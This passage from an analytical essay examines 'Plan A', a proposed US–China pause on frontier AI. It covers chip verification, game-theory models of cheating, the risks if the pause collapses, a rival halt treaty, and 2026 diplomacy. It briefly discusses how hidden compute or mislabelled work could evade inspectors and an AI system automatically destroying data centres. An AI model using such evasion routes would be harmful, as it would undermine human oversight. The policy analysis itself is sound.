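Inspectors would have four tasks, and existing methods are enough for only part of the work:

| Task | Available now | Still needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the chips | Sales records, electricity use, visits to count chips | Reliable devices that report a chip's location |
| Distinguish serving customers from training | Company logs, records of how chips are connected | Kits that restrict a data centre to inference |
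| Confirm the shares | Logs and outside auditors | Monitoring devices that neither side can tamper with and that protect privacy |
| Look for hidden compute | Spying, whistleblowers, factory records | Good estimates of how many chips smugglers have moved |

Locating chips is the easiest task. Most of them are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and inspectors can use sales records to find most of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips this way.

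Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, but a model that answers customers can run on a small group of chips, which receives a question and sends back text. Inspectors could therefore restrict the connections between groups, leaving the chips able to serve customers but not to train a large model. This would work less well against reinforcement learning, because a model trained this way spends much of its time producing answers, which looks like serving customers.

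To confirm the shares, inspectors need to know what the chips were used for. They could record the traffic in a data centre's cables, rerun a random sample of the jobs, and compare the results with the company's declarations. If one job in a hundred were secretly capability research, a sample of 500 jobs would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one, though somebody would still have to recognise it. Alexander, who has recommended grants to organisations building this verification technology, says it would take one to two years to get ready.

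The recordings are also a threat to privacy. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a blogger objects that governments could read almost everything people do with AI. The plan's guarantee that companies keep no record of conversations covers only a small pool of compute, equal to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide. Kokotajlo replied that Plan A would still work if this private pool were much larger. Enlarging it would be sensible, but inspectors would have to verify the use of every private chip in some other way.

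Wrong labels may be a bigger problem than missing chips. Dean and Larsen hope that auditors of American companies could reduce their error to about 6 percent of compute. If inspectors in China did no better, mislabelled work could take up four times the 1.5 percent of compute they had failed to locate. They could at least return to a suspicious data centre if they knew where it was.

The AI Futures Project calculates that a project using the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. Gan's formula gives a similar answer. A secret project with 1.5 percent of the leader's initial compute, all of it used for research, would need about 15 years to get through the takeoff period if it never acquired more chips. With 6 percent, it would need seven to eight years. Both figures leave out published research, which would help a secret project as much as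 it helps everyone else.

### How growing compute shortens the warning

During a pause the models stay the same, but the number of chips keeps rising. A state that cheats later in the pause can therefore advance faster, and its rival has less time to notice and respond, which is what the "clock" in Gan's title refers to.

Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimates that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. In the model, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from copying.

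Suppose both sides pause while their compute doubles every six months. If the follower starts cheating after a year, it has four times as many chips as at the start and catches up in 8.6 months instead of 12. If it starts after two years, it catches up in 5.7 months.

Whether a state cheats depends on the payoffs. In Gan's example, each state gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A state that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If its rival discovers the cheating in time and restarts its own programme, the cheater gets only 1.0. A 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is what the state would get by complying.

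As the time available shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to keep that chance at 32 percent. Monitoring is worth at most 1.5 to either state, the difference in value between pausing together and racing.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost to each state of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
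| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 after 18.9 months, and the agreement is then no longer worth keeping. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, it could last only 10.9 months. If both states promised to do the same amount of safety research, the agreement would last 25.5 months instead of 18.9, because a safer pause is worth more to both.

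Despite these dates, Plan A's five-year pause is possible on Gan's reasoning, at least if the follower remains as far behind. Compute grows much more slowly during that pause than in Gan's analysis, where it grows about ninefold in 18.9 months. According to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay from the AI research group Forethought, compute in the Plan A scenario grows by about 26 to 100 percent a year from 2034. At those rates, ninefold growth would take between three and nine and a half years.

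Plan A, however, is meant to let other countries catch up. In Gan's model, a follower that starts the pause six months behind the leader, but with as much compute, could catch up in 4.4 months. The two states could not reach an agreement at the original cost of monitoring but could at half that cost, so lowering the cost of verification matters most when the states are nearly equal.

The payoffs are assumptions. Gan's deterrent is the leader's threat to restart its programme, and the assumption that the leader would gain by carrying it out is especially doubtful. If the resulting race had an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, a leader that discovered cheating would do better to keep waiting, and the follower would know it. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. Destroying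 the cheater's chips might be a more believable response, but Gan does not model it.

The benefit of a joint pause depends on what happens afterwards. A 12-month pause by both states lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent, hardly better than the 29 percent from a pause by the leader alone. But an agreement can make a longer pause possible. Two years would lower the chance to 7 percent, and three years to 2.3 percent. These figures assume that the first state to finish the takeoff period somehow ends the danger from both. If the follower instead completes its own dangerous development, a two-year pause leaves the chance at 79 percent. An agreement would therefore have to govern the restart as well as the pause.

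### When rivals would hold back without inspectors

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two companies would restrain themselves without a treaty. They answer by comparing the growth in profit that racing brings with its danger.

Suppose a company's profit grows by 60 percent a year if it alone advances at full speed, and by 20 percent a year if both companies do. Safety knowledge advances half as fast as capability does in a race, so a company that keeps pace with safety advances at half speed. If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow 10 percentage points faster. When the yearly hazard from racing is below 10 percent, this extra growth outweighs the danger and restraint cannot last. If one company races whatever happens, the other's profit grows 30 percentage points faster if it races too. Above a hazard of 30 percent, the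 danger outweighs even that gain, and permanent racing is not stable. Between 10 and 30 percent, the companies may settle into either racing or restraint, depending on what each expects of the other.

In that middle range, one company can't bring about restraint simply by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that waits for its rival to catch up and then has to race anyway earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had never waited. The leader would gain from waiting only if the rival then joined it in holding back.

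Secrecy makes restraint harder. With the growth rates above, a discount rate of 30 percent and a constant yearly hazard of 15 percent, restraint survives if each company learns about the other's new models within about 15 months. At a hazard of 20 percent, restraint can survive a delay of nearly three years, and above 30 percent it can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators work inside them.

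The comparison with the United States and China is weakest on secrecy. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a hidden model produces no revenue and poses no danger until its owner releases it. A government could immediately use a secret model for hacking or further research, so states would probably need to see each other's progress much sooner than companies need to.

### If the agreement breaks down

Forethought's main objection to Plan A is that chips keep accumulating, which would make an intelligence explosion faster if the agreement collapsed. Compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster. An explosion that would once have taken a year could take two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. A cheater could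 also immediately use every dangerous technique that researchers had published and governments had banned.

How much this matters depends on the danger without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion is coming anyway and is almost certain to be fatal, speeding it up does little extra harm. If an intelligence explosion would otherwise be unlikely, the accumulated chips could create a danger that did not exist before.

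The AI Futures Project replies that the two sides would destroy the new chips. Forethought doubts that they could do so quickly enough, since a few days' delay might let a cheater finish, or copy its model to safety. It doubts even more that they would choose to, because a state would fear losing its own data centres if it destroyed a cheater's, just as fear of retaliation prevents nuclear attacks.

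China would have particular reason to hesitate before punishing American cheating. In Plan A, it has 57 percent as much compute as the United States by 2040. Each country also keeps a reserve that the other can't destroy, about equal to the compute it had before the agreement. China's reserve is a tenth the size of the American one, so punishing the United States would reduce China's compute from 57 percent of the American total to 10 percent.

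Forethought suggests letting a highly reliable AI system destroy the data centres automatically. That would avoid the hesitation, but people who might recognise a false alarm would no longer be involved in the decision.

It might be better to stop building chips and let software improve slowly. Less compute would accumulate, and governments that changed their minds could build more chips, which is far easier than persuading them to destroy existing ones. But secret projects can steal software more easily than chips, and having plenty of chips lets developers make models more capable without giving up reasoning that people can read. Forethought leans towards restricting hardware first but is unsure, and it still supports the basic idea of Plan A. The argument that a halt on chips is easier to reverse is persuasive, because nobody yet knows whether mutual destruction would work.

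### Deciding what to forbid

The blogger who raised the privacy objection also complains that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that covers both countries.

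States that could each destroy much of the other's economy would want something better than that before signing. They would also worry that the other side might use that power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. A country whose economy depended less on chips could gain an advantage by destroying everyone's chips.

Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better design. He added that transparency and mutual destruction would improve on today's situation even if governments had to settle each dispute as it arose. His reply answers the charge that Plan A would be worse than nothing, but it doesn't show that anyone would sign. A simple improvement would be to forbid every new training method until both governments had approved it. Inspectors would then know what to enforce while the politicians argued. But each side would have a veto, and a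 government whose proposals were vetoed too often might leave the agreement.

### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed a stricter agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track chips, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI. The ban would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, whereas Plan A's target for superintelligence is around 2040. The AI Futures Project takes a long halt seriously, and one of its members wrote that such a halt "might even be better than Plan A".

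Both agreements would depend on finding and inspecting chips. The treaty would also require governments to stop people from developing dangerous ideas, which is harder to check because people can work out an algorithm on paper. One critic of Plan A argues that a ban is necessary because, if researchers publish everything, somebody may discover how to build superintelligence with a few chips, and inspecting data centres would then not help. The critic would restrict publication and place Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another commenter points out that both governments would then learn any dangerous method and could use it secretly.

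The choice also depends on who could solve the remaining safety problems. Kokotajlo thinks that human researchers alone would probably fail even with a decade, but that vast numbers of trustworthy, expert-level AI systems might succeed in a few years. A halt would rule out building those systems. Supporters of a halt can answer that Plan A requires building them before anyone knows how to make them trustworthy, and would rely on guarded data centres until then.

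Alexander argues against a long halt on the grounds that agreements between rivals rarely last. The main US–Russian treaties limiting nuclear weapons survived for a few decades, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. This record favours a plan that achieves something before it collapses. But if a halt collapsed, the world would probably have weaker models than if Plan A collapsed, so the record does not settle which agreement is safer.

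### Diplomacy in December 2026

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI accidents, but they have not agreed to limit AI. In September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that affect national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the proposal as part of the two countries' first dialogue on AI. At a summit in Washington that week, they agreed to set up a channel for these reports and to hold another high-level exchange by November, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The channel could help contain an accident, but it would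 not show either side how far the other's research had advanced.

President Trump has repeatedly rejected closer cooperation. Two days after the summit he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). *Trump avviser KI-samarbeid* (Gillund, 2026) reports that on 29 September, the day he signed the voluntary accord with American companies, he rejected both a slowdown and joint safety work with China. He also opposed global rules when he met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a safety agreement at that meeting, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) stresses the leaders' differences. The phrase "minimum guardrails" is therefore weak evidence of a real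 commitment.

In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to address security risks together and keep AI under human control. China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that China presents the organization as a way to share AI with developing countries, and that Pakistan, a founding member, has warned against denying them technology in the name of safety.

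China may still refuse to allow inspectors in its data centres. The critic of Plan A doubts that a confident, rising power would agree to inspections this intrusive merely because it was eight months behind. Kokotajlo replied that whichever side is falling behind has more reason to want an agreement. China is asking the United States to loosen its chip controls, which the United States tightened just before the Shenzhen meeting. The United States could offer access to chips in return for inspections, but neither government has publicly proposed this.

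Amodei told the UN Security Council in September that governments could start with limited agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then develop ways to verify each other's promises. On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The independent checks could give inspectors practice, but Britain has not proposed limits on compute or a minimum share for safety research.
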